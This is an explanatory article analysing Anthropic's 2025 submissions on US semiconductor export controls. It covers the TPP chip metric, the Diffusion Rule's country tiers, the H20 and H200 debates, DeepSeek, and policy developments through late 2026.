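# Anthropic's 2025 submissions to the US government on semiconductor export controls

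## The export rules of early 2025 and the documents Anthropic filed

In 2025 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the AI model Claude, repeatedly asked the US government to keep and tighten its limits on selling advanced AI chips abroad. Developers use tens of thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and the United States has tried to keep them out of China since 2022. Anthropic made two main filings. On 6 March it responded to a White House request for ideas, and on 29 April it commented on a rule that the Biden administration had issued in its final week. The company wrote both for officials who already knew the export rules, and several of its requests were to adjust specific numbers in those rules.

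### Licences and the controls on China

An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of licences for chips. It writes the list of controlled items, reviews applications together with the departments of State, Defense and Energy, and enforces the rules. Some shipments qualify for a "licence exception", which lets the exporter skip the application if it meets set conditions. For the rest, the outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced in advance, which may be a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial.

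The controls also apply after an item leaves the United States, so a buyer in Malaysia needs permission to send a controlled chip on to China. And they cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software, including Nvidia's best chips, which are made in Taiwan.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. It expected the Chinese military to use such chips to design weapons and plan operations, and the Chinese state to use them for surveillance. A year later BIS judged that chips just outside the limits could train AI models almost as well as the restricted ones, and that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore changed the technical test for restricted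 chips and extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might travel on to China. The requirement also covered any company with its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company operated. Applications for China itself faced a presumption of denial.

### How BIS measures a chip

The 2023 test rests on a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP:

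TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying two numbers and adding a third. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate for these steps, in trillions per second. Manufacturers' data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, an exporter multiplies the operations per second on the data sheet by the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. If the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Exporters must use the figure for ordinary calculations, not the higher one that chips reach when they can skip zeros.

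Nvidia's H100, the usual unit for counting chip exports, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The TPP is about the same at 8 bits, because the chip performs about twice as many operations per second.

A data-centre chip falls under the strictest control if its TPP is at least 4,800, and the H100's is more than three times that. It also falls under that control if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the density test to stop buyers from getting around the TPP limit by joining together a larger number of smaller chips. For example, two chips with a TPP of 2,400 each match one chip at 4,800, but neither reaches the limit by itself.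 Under the density test, each is controlled if its logic area is about 405 square millimetres or less. Chips in a band somewhat below these limits could still go to China if the exporter notified BIS 25 days ahead and the agency did not object.

Neither number measures memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processors, so Nvidia could still sell the H20, a chip it had designed for China, without a licence when Anthropic wrote to the government in March 2025.

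### The Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025, a company in India or Poland could buy H100s without a US export licence. The "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", or Diffusion Rule, was meant to end that. The White House announced the rule on 13 January in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which gave one aim as ensuring that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export chips above the 4,800 line (or the density line) to any country, but relaxed the requirement far more for some destinations than for others.

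The three country groups soon went by the informal names of Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3:

- Tier 1 consisted of the United States and eighteen partners. Six were outside Europe (Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand) and twelve in it: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies located there could generally buy without a licence after certifying that they would not pass the chips on, provided that their parent company also had its headquarters in the group.
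- Tier 3 consisted of the countries under a US arms embargo, China among them, plus Macau. BIS left the strict existing rules for them as they were.
- Tier 2 was everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Most of the rule's machinery concerned this group.

A Tier 2 buyer could get chips in several ways, each with its own limit. BIS stated the limits in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so dividing a limit by that figure gives the equivalent number of H100s.

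| Ceiling for Tier 2 | TPP | Approximate H100s |
|---|---|---|
| No-licence threshold, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country allocation, total for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country allocation if the government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated user, per company and country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
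| National validated user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The results come out so round that BIS probably started from H100s and worked backwards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval of licence applications until a country had used up its allocation, and would refuse further applications after that. A data-centre operator could avoid this ceiling by becoming a "validated end user" if BIS and its partner agencies vetted it and it accepted security conditions. Chips going to a national validated user did not count against the country's allocation, and several such users could operate in one country. By 2027 a single one could have held more than six times as many chips as the whole default allocation. The rule was therefore looser than the figure of 50,000 H100s alone suggests, because that figure capped only the unvetted part of a country's market. To keep even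 validated users from reaching the frontier, BIS set their ceilings about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

Companies from Tier 1 countries, such as the large American cloud providers, could apply for a broader status, that of universal validated end user. A single authorisation would then let them build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. In return they had to accept limits on where they put their computing power:

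- no more than 25% of the company's total outside Tier 1
- no more than 7% in any one country outside Tier 1
- for companies with headquarters in the United States, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American company owning the equivalent of a million H100s could thus have placed up to 500,000 abroad, of which at most 250,000 could have gone to Tier 2 countries and at most 70,000 to any one of them. These limits applied only to companies that took the universal status. The rule contained no general duty to build at home, and companies without that status could still seek ordinary licences or national authorisations for their foreign sites. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) praises the rule's "domestic compute requirements" as a means of getting AI infrastructure built in America, a description that needs qualifying because the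 requirements did not bind every company.

BIS also put a licence requirement on the weights of the most powerful AI models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations whose developers had not published the weights. The rule put no new restriction on foreign customers using these models over the internet.

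The rule took legal effect on 13 January, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, which was also the deadline for public comments. BIS said the four-month gap gave companies time to study the rule and respond to it. BIS never enforced the new requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records the agency's announcement that it would rescind them.

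### What Anthropic filed

The March document answered a request for information, an open invitation to send in ideas, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting material for an AI Action Plan. Such a response has no legal force, and the office does not have to reply. Anthropic (2025) covered six areas in ten pages: government testing of AI models for national security risks, export controls, security at AI laboratories, energy supply, the use of AI by federal agencies, and the monitoring of AI's effects on the economy. In a post about the filing, Anthropic listed export controls second, after testing. The filing's chip proposals take up little more than a page.

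A comment on a rule is more formal. It addresses the existing text of a particular regulation and goes into that regulation's public file, under its number. For most federal rules, the agency must publish a draft and consider comments before it acts. Export controls are exempt from this requirement, so the Diffusion Rule was already in force when BIS asked for comments on it.

Comments can still have an effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 relevant comments on its 2022 controls and answered them under 78 topics in the 2023 rule. Some commenters had complained that the old measure of chip speed relied on the word "operations", which had no agreed meaning in the industry. BIS agreed and wrote the TPP formula with the help of a technical advisory committee. It was less receptive to a request for longer lead times, replying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given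 Chinese buyers time to stockpile. Anthropic made much the same argument in April 2025 against any pause in the Diffusion Rule.

The day after filing its comment, Anthropic published a short version for the general public as a blog post, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), which has no official standing. Later in the year Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, and Tarun Chhabra, who leads its national security policy work, took the case to Congress. Congress does not issue licences, but it can change the law and sets BIS's budget. A witness submits a written statement, answers questions at the hearing, and often receives further questions to answer in writing, all of which becomes part of the hearing record.

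| Date (2025) | Author | Addressee | Legal status | Request on chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Anthropic | Office of Science and Technology Policy | Response to a request for information | Control the H20; require anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries; lower the no-licence threshold; fund BIS enforcement |
| 29 April | Anthropic | BIS | Comment on a rule | Keep the Diffusion Rule and do not pause it; let secure Tier 2 countries earn more chips; lower the threshold; fund BIS |
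| 30 April | Anthropic | General public | Blog post | Summary of the April comment |
| 25 June | Jack Clark | House of Representatives | Testimony | Keep and strengthen controls on chips for China |
| 23 July | Anthropic | General public | Blog post on the AI Action Plan | Objection to renewed H20 sales to China |
| 10 September | Jack Clark | House of Representatives | Written answers for the hearing record | Restatement and extension of the earlier requests |
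| 2 December | Tarun Chhabra | Senate | Testimony | Keep and strengthen controls on chips for China |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued for the controls early in the year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay on his website. The April comment cites the essay.

The proposals in the seven documents overlap. Anthropic reused much of the March text in its April comment, including the description of the company, the definition of "powerful AI" and, word for word, the whole paragraph on the no-licence threshold. The differences are small. Anthropic dropped its request to control the H20 because the administration had restricted the chip by then. In March it had proposed agreements between governments as a condition that countries at high risk of smuggling must meet before hosting more than 50,000 American chips. In April it kept that condition and also presented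 the agreements as a way for Tier 2 countries to obtain more chips. It now wanted the agreements to cover remote access from China to computing power as well as smuggling.

The larger change is that Anthropic offered more evidence in April. Its March filing had seven footnotes and gave hardly any evidence for its chip proposals. The April comment has fifty-three footnotes and contains most of the company's factual case for the controls.

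## The argument for keeping a lead in computing power

Anthropic bases its April comment on the claim that progress in AI depends above all on computing power, or "compute", the amount of calculation that a developer's chips can do. It argues that more compute produces more capable models, and that extremely capable models may be only a year or two away. It also argues that China cannot make enough good chips, so limits on American chips hold the country back more each year. Finally, it argues that without a worldwide rule, American companies would put their data centres in other countries.

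The first step relies on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which a model improves as developers increase its size, training data and training compute. Since 2010, the compute used to train notable AI systems has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years.

Anthropic treats export controls as urgent because it forecasts that "powerful AI" could emerge by late 2026 or 2027. The term means systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, operate a computer as an office worker would, and work on a task alone for days or weeks. If the forecast is right, even a short delay to China's progress could matter a great deal, though it would matter little if AI takes decades to change economies and armies.

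The third step is that the advantage compounds. The Diffusion Rule would have frozen the speed of the chips that China could legally buy, while American chips kept improving. Anthropic warns that by 2027, countries using older, permitted chips could face training costs ten times higher. The arithmetic roughly works. A chip just under the rule's limit is about as fast as Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and the comment puts the doubling time for chip power at two years, which gives a factor of about eleven over seven years. But this assumes that China can get only the American chips the rule permits. Huawei's Ascend 910C, the best Chinese chip in the comment, is about two and a half times as fast as the limit, so the actual increase in training costs depends on how many such chips Huawei can make.

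### Efficiency and quantity

The comment compares American and Chinese chips by the calculation they do per watt of electricity:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Watts | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 312 | 400 | 0.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 910 | 2019 | 320 | 350 | 0.91 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 2,500 | 1,200 | 2.08 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2024 | 780 | 750 | 1.04 |

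By this measure, Nvidia improved by 167% between its two chips and Huawei by 14%. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists a lower speed for Huawei's 2019 chip, 256 trillion operations per second at 310 watts, which would raise Huawei's gain to about 26%, still far below Nvidia's.

Energy efficiency is an odd measure, though, because China has plenty of electricity. Anthropic's own Senate witness, Chhabra (2025), testified in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times the American figure. China also keeps 80–100% more capacity than it needs, compared with about 15% on a typical American regional grid. Electricity also costs little compared with the chips. A 910C running all year uses about 6,600 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $660 at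 ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Its predecessor, the 910B, sold for around $16,000.

The comment's table contains a better argument in its column for raw speed, which shows that it takes more than three 910Cs to match one GB200. The number of chips matters even more. According to Blablová and Rahman, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 910Bs in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, and fewer than half of its chips at this level work, compared with about 90% at TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips. Chhabra told senators that the best American chips were around four times as capable as China's and were probably produced in a hundred times the quantity.

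If manufacturing is the bottleneck, then the controls on chipmaking machines produce much of the effect that the comment attributes to controls on chips. The comment mentions those machines but proposes no new measures on them. Chhabra did ask for new measures on the machines, and called them America's most durable leverage.

### The slowdown in Chinese training compute

As evidence that controls had already worked, the comment cites the research group Epoch AI, which reports that American labs had increased the compute in their largest training runs by a factor of 4.8 a year since late 2021, compared with 2.9 for Chinese labs. At those rates, the ratio of American to Chinese compute in these runs grows by about two-thirds every year.

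Epoch AI took the ten models with the most training compute at each point in time, kept those that work with language, and fitted trend lines. It compared China with the rest of the world, so the faster-growing group is not purely American. The timing is more awkward for Anthropic, because Chinese growth slowed in October 2021, a year before the United States restricted AI chip exports to China. An alternative fit dates the slowdown to April 2021 and puts Chinese growth afterwards at 3.5 times a year.

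The October 2022 controls therefore cannot have started the slowdown. Earlier American measures against Huawei and SMIC probably did not cause it either, because Chinese developers trained mostly on Nvidia chips, which they could still buy. The later controls may have kept Chinese growth from recovering, but the trend lines alone cannot show that.

### DeepSeek as evidence for both sides

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best on reasoning tests. In its comment, Anthropic quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as evidence that the export controls hurt Chinese companies. According to the comment, Liang called the chip embargo the main constraint and said Chinese companies need two to four times the computing power of American ones.

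The remarks come from a July 2024 interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. Liang attributes the first doubling to model structure and training methods and the second to less efficient use of data, neither of which concerns chips. He brings up the embargo separately, when asked about fundraising, saying that the problem has never been money but the bans on advanced chips.

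Anthropic took its wording from an article in *MIT Technology Review*, which a forum user, Burnsy, reposted as *How a top Chinese AI model overcame US sanctions*. The comment's quotation includes a comparison with American labs that is not in the article. The article also draws the opposite lesson, that early evidence suggested the controls were not working as intended and were pushing Chinese start-ups to become more efficient.

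In its blog post the next day, Anthropic went further, writing that chip restrictions required Chinese companies to use "2-4x more power". Without the word "computing", the phrase sounds like it refers to electricity. The post also attributes to American policy an engineering weakness that Liang said DeepSeek was working to fix. Liang's original remark does give the controls some support, since a lab that needs more computing power for each result will suffer more from a chip shortage.

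Anthropic also cites DeepSeek as a sign of how fast China is catching up. This is consistent with its other use of the example, because DeepSeek had bought 10,000 A100s before the controls covered them. But using the example both ways makes the argument hard to refute, since a Chinese lab's success can be attributed to American chips and its failure to the controls.

A fairer test is what happened as those chips aged. In July 2026, Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported on minutes of a DeepSeek investor meeting. According to the minutes, which DeepSeek had not confirmed, Liang put the company 12 to 18 months behind the American leaders and blamed the whole gap on computing resources. That is close to Anthropic's view, although a founder addressing investors has reason to say that more resources would solve the problem. The minutes also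 include a claim that DeepSeek achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of the computing power.

### Keeping data centres in America

The fourth step in the comment's argument concerns friendly countries more than China. Americans developed solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, but Chinese firms now control over 90% of the solar industry and 80% of battery production capacity. America's share of chip production fell from 40% in 1990 to 12%. Anthropic expected data centres to move abroad too, because some governments were offering American companies enormous sums and ample energy to build on their territory. It warned that within three to five years the United States might depend on foreign data centres to run its models and perhaps to train them.

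The argument relied on a shortage of advanced chips. If Washington controlled where the chips went, foreign investors who wanted large amounts of computing power would have to pay for data centres in America.

The comparison with solar panels is loose. China took over solar manufacturing with its own companies, whereas an American firm that builds in the Gulf still owns its chips and can stop sending more. The host government does gain some control over the site, which is a reasonable worry. But Chhabra's figures show a problem with the remedy. Chips kept in the United States may have to wait for power if American grids cannot supply enough, and the Diffusion Rule would not have added any generating capacity.

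### Lost markets and Chinese self-reliance

Oracle and Nvidia objected that American companies would lose foreign markets under strict controls, which would encourage customers to look elsewhere. Nvidia had the most to lose in China, where it once held 90% of the market for AI chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the share at 50%. Blablová and Rahman recount that Huang lobbied President Trump in person, warning of a $5.5 billion loss and arguing that America needed to keep exporting chips to stay ahead in AI.

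Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, worries more about the long run. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Ding argues that controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganize so that later controls can't reach them. Those risks might be acceptable if AI transformed the balance of power within two years. But Ding's research on earlier technologies such as electricity suggests that the effects take decades, and by then the United States would have used up its leverage.

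Anthropic replies that China seeks self-reliance whatever Washington does. Chhabra told the Senate that Beijing wants to be independent of foreign inputs while making other countries dependent on Chinese products, and would buy American chips only until it could replace them. *2028*, a paper Anthropic published in May 2026, adds that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls.

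This shows that the controls did not create the ambition, but they could still speed up progress toward it. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia becomes a customer for Huawei, and its programmers help to improve Huawei's software. In the short run this probably matters little, because Huawei already cannot make enough chips, and extra customers do not get it better chipmaking machines. The objection becomes stronger as Chinese chip factories improve.

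Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It buys computing power, which it says is in short supply, and each chip that cannot be exported is one more for American buyers. It also competes with Chinese developers, whose models are often much cheaper. These interests do not make its argument wrong, but they gave officials reason to check its figures.

The company counters by pointing to its September 2025 decision to bar firms with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude anywhere in the world. Chhabra described this as putting national security ahead of near-term profit, but did not tell the Senate how much revenue was involved. Anthropic lost customers because of the ban, but it also benefited because the ban made it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from Claude.

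### The forecasts in late 2026

Anthropic was right about Chinese production. Its May 2026 paper cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The DeepSeek minutes also identify production capacity as Huawei's main constraint. The comment's claim about software now looks weaker. The comment cited a reported DeepSeek judgement that Chinese chips and software would need years to become a workable alternative, but according to the 2026 minutes, Huawei's remaining software problems should be largely solved within a year.

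The lead in chips has not produced a comparable lead in models. Epoch AI found that from 2023 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Yu (2026) reported in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the Beijing company Moonshot AI came close to the leading American systems in July 2026 with its model Kimi K3, despite limited computing resources. Moonshot faced allegations that it had used restricted Nvidia chips and improperly copied abilities from American models. By late November, a forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the gap at up to nine months.

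Anthropic attributes the small gap to two workarounds. Chinese labs use American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad, and they train their models on the answers of better ones, which is called "distillation". If Anthropic is right, blocking both should slow the labs down.

Early signs are consistent with this argument. On 19 November 2026, a US rule began to require licences for foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, has missed the planned November release of its next flagship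 model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation.

This is better evidence for the importance of compute than anything in the April comment, because it comes from the companies that the controls are meant to slow. But it is a forecast from anonymous sources, and Z.AI's delay began before the new rule could have had much effect. In the same week, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size, so scarcity may be encouraging efficiency, as the critics expected.

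### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

The May paper keeps the core of the 2025 argument, that compute is the most important ingredient and that the chance to secure a lead will not last. It adds a target that the April comment lacked, a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To reach it, Anthropic wants the government to stop chip smuggling, close off foreign data centres to Chinese labs, tighten the controls on chipmaking machines and act against distillation.

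Anthropic also dropped some weak arguments. The paper measures Huawei by its total output instead of its efficiency per watt, and lists cheap, abundant energy among China's strengths. It replaces the warning about data centres moving abroad with a call to promote American chips and models around the world. This is closer to what Oracle and Nvidia wanted, but only for customers who are not Chinese.

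A safety argument has become more prominent. Anthropic contends that companies in a close race will feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and that a clear American lead would leave more room for caution and for talks with China. Ding doubts that a large lead necessarily makes AI safer and thinks tighter chip controls will undermine those talks.

Ding also accuses Anthropic of moving its deadline from 2026 to 2028, which is not quite fair. The paper gives 2028 as the year by which transformative AI should have arrived, and that is compatible with the earlier forecast of late 2026 or 2027.

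### Model weights and the controls on Anthropic

In its April comment, Anthropic asks for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" as well as on chips. A rival that copied an American model's weights would get the result of the training without needing the chips for it. The Diffusion Rule already required licences for the most powerful unpublished weights, and the comment does not specify which others, if any, should be restricted. By December Chhabra was asking for broader restrictions that would limit the use of leading American models by companies headquartered in China.

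In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to the models and blocked foreign access to them. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The restrictions had gone well beyond what Anthropic requested in 2025, since they applied to foreign users in general and to the use of the models as well as their weights.

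## The H20 and the sale of Nvidia chips to China

The H20 needed no licence in March 2025 because Nvidia had designed it to stay just under the limits that BIS set in October 2023. By the commonly published specifications, the H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and its processor covers about 814 square millimetres, the same as the H100's. That gives:

TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

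The H20 was far below the strictest control, which started at a TPP of 4,800, but much closer to the lower band, for which exporters had to notify BIS. A data-centre chip fell into that band if it had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP was little more than 1% below 2,400, and its density was about 9% below 3.2.

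The H20's large processor helped keep it below the density limit. Nvidia switched off much of an H100-sized chip instead of making a smaller one, which lowered the TPP but left the area unchanged. With the same TPP, any processor of 740 square millimetres or less would have reached the limit.

On memory bandwidth, which the limits ignored, the H20 was better than the H100:

| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
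|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 3,350 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 3,200 |

### Why memory bandwidth matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to move the model's weights from memory to its processors. A model with 30 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 60 gigabytes. An H20 needs 15 milliseconds to read that much, but only about 0.4 milliseconds for the calculations, so its processors are idle most of the time. For a single user, it can produce at most about 67 tokens per second, compared with 56 for the H100 and 53 for the 910C.

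The H20's lead shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. At about 37 users, the H20 takes as long to do its calculations as to read the weights, and more users slow it down. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 users. But the chip also has to read a separate record of each user's conversation, which grows with the length of the text, so bandwidth matters most for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

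The same ability is useful in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Much of the computing goes into writing the attempts. A developer would need almost seven H20s to match the raw computing power of one H100. In its March filing, Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training, but said it excelled at producing text for reinforcement learning.

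### Anthropic's requests and the government's decisions

In March Anthropic called the H20's legal status a "loophole" that the Trump administration had the opportunity to close. The administration did so about five weeks later, in April, when it told Nvidia that the company would need a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory bandwidth. Anthropic praised the new requirement in its comment on the Diffusion Rule at the end of that month.

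The timing does not show that Anthropic caused the restriction. The leaders of the House committee on China had asked for controls on the H20 in January, after DeepSeek released R1. In July, the administration said it would allow sales again, and Anthropic's objections did not change that decision.

Anthropic made those objections in its 23 July post on the AI Action Plan. It agreed with the plan that the United States should deny its adversaries advanced computing power, and argued that selling the H20 contradicted that aim. Anthropic conceded that Huawei makes chips with more raw computing power than the H20. By the figures above, the 910C has more than five times as much. Anthropic argued instead that no Chinese-made chip matched the H20's bandwidth and that Huawei could not make enough chips of any kind. The argument about supply is stronger, since the 910C's bandwidth is only 20% lower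 than the H20's.

In September, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) wrote in *Questions for the Record*, a set of answers to the House, that the H20's inference performance was about double that of Huawei's 910C and 20% above the H100's. Clark took both figures from a social media post by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and reported no tests by Anthropic. The 20% figure matches the H20's bandwidth advantage over the H100. The gap with the 910C is harder to explain, because the H20 has only 25% more bandwidth. Huawei's weaker software may account for some of the remaining difference.

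Clark also cited $16 billion in H20 orders that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese firms had placed in the first quarter of 2025. The orders are good evidence that Chinese companies wanted the chip. But Clark exaggerated when he told Congress that the H20 would let Chinese developers train and deploy leading models "in weeks rather than years". A chip with 15% of the H100's computing power would not speed up initial training that much, and Clark gave no calculation to support the claim.

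By December the debate was about the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. Chhabra praised the administration for refusing to sell China Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and urged it to refuse "H200-class chips" as well. Chhabra told senators that relaxing the controls would look like a strategic mistake on the scale of admitting China to the World Trade Organization. Within a week, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers.

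### The case for selling

Nvidia had a clear financial interest in selling chips to China. Huang estimated the Chinese market for data-centre chips at about $50 billion a year, according to a summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call by the software company VectorShift. He also argued that the sales served the US national interest, telling a podcaster in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

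Administration officials made two further arguments in July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best ones. Software written for Nvidia's chips does not run on Huawei's without changes, so a developer who starts with Nvidia has a reason to keep using its chips. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued that without American competition Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the income to expand abroad.

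Chhabra replied with the example of 5G telephone networks, where foreign technology filled the gaps in China's supply until Chinese companies could compete worldwide. David Feith, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council early in Trump's second term, made a related point about market share in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (Feith, 2026). He measured success by how widely the world uses American models and cloud services as well as chips. A Chinese company with more Nvidia chips can offer better models and cloud services in other countries, at the expense of American ones.

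Huawei's production problems weaken Sacks's argument. Feith cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Because there were so few Huawei chips to displace, American chips would mostly have added to China's computing power. Lutnick's argument holds up better over the long run, but only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips.

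### From the 15% arrangement to the January 2026 rule

In August 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government received 15% of the proceeds. Later that month Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that the government had not published a regulation to put this into effect, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had sold no H20s to China that quarter, but thought it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the next quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved.

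Nvidia's H20 sales in the next quarter were about $50 million, according to VectorShift, and the large orders did not arrive. The government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

The H200 arrangement had a firmer legal basis. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below two limits, a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip has to be under both:

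| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The H200 is well within the limits. AMD's chip is within 1% of the TPP limit, so BIS may well have chosen that number to include it. The rule also tested memory bandwidth, which had been the basis of Anthropic's complaint about the H20. But BIS set the bandwidth limit more than 60% above the H20's, and the H200 has almost seven times the H20's computing power, so China could now apply for a much better chip than the one Anthropic had wanted to stop.

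The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to these licences:

- The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, and that the sale will not take up factory capacity needed for them.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.
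- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.

The 50% condition limits China's share of each product, but the number of chips Nvidia can send there rises with its American sales. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China.

The testing requirement also means that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China, and the US government collects a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the administration chose an import tariff rather than another share of the proceeds. The easier review applies only to chips shipped from the United States, and the presumption of denial remains for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

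### Approvals, deliveries and Beijing's response

BIS approved far more chips than China received. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made the licence records public. They show that BIS approved 879,868 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. Both are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, though BIS approved some of the licences before the buyers were listed.

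If all the approved chips were H200s, they would have the computing power of roughly 220,000 to 350,000 B300s, more than the highest estimate Feith cites for Huawei's production in all of 2026. A B300 is about two and a half to four times as fast as an H200, depending on the type of calculation.

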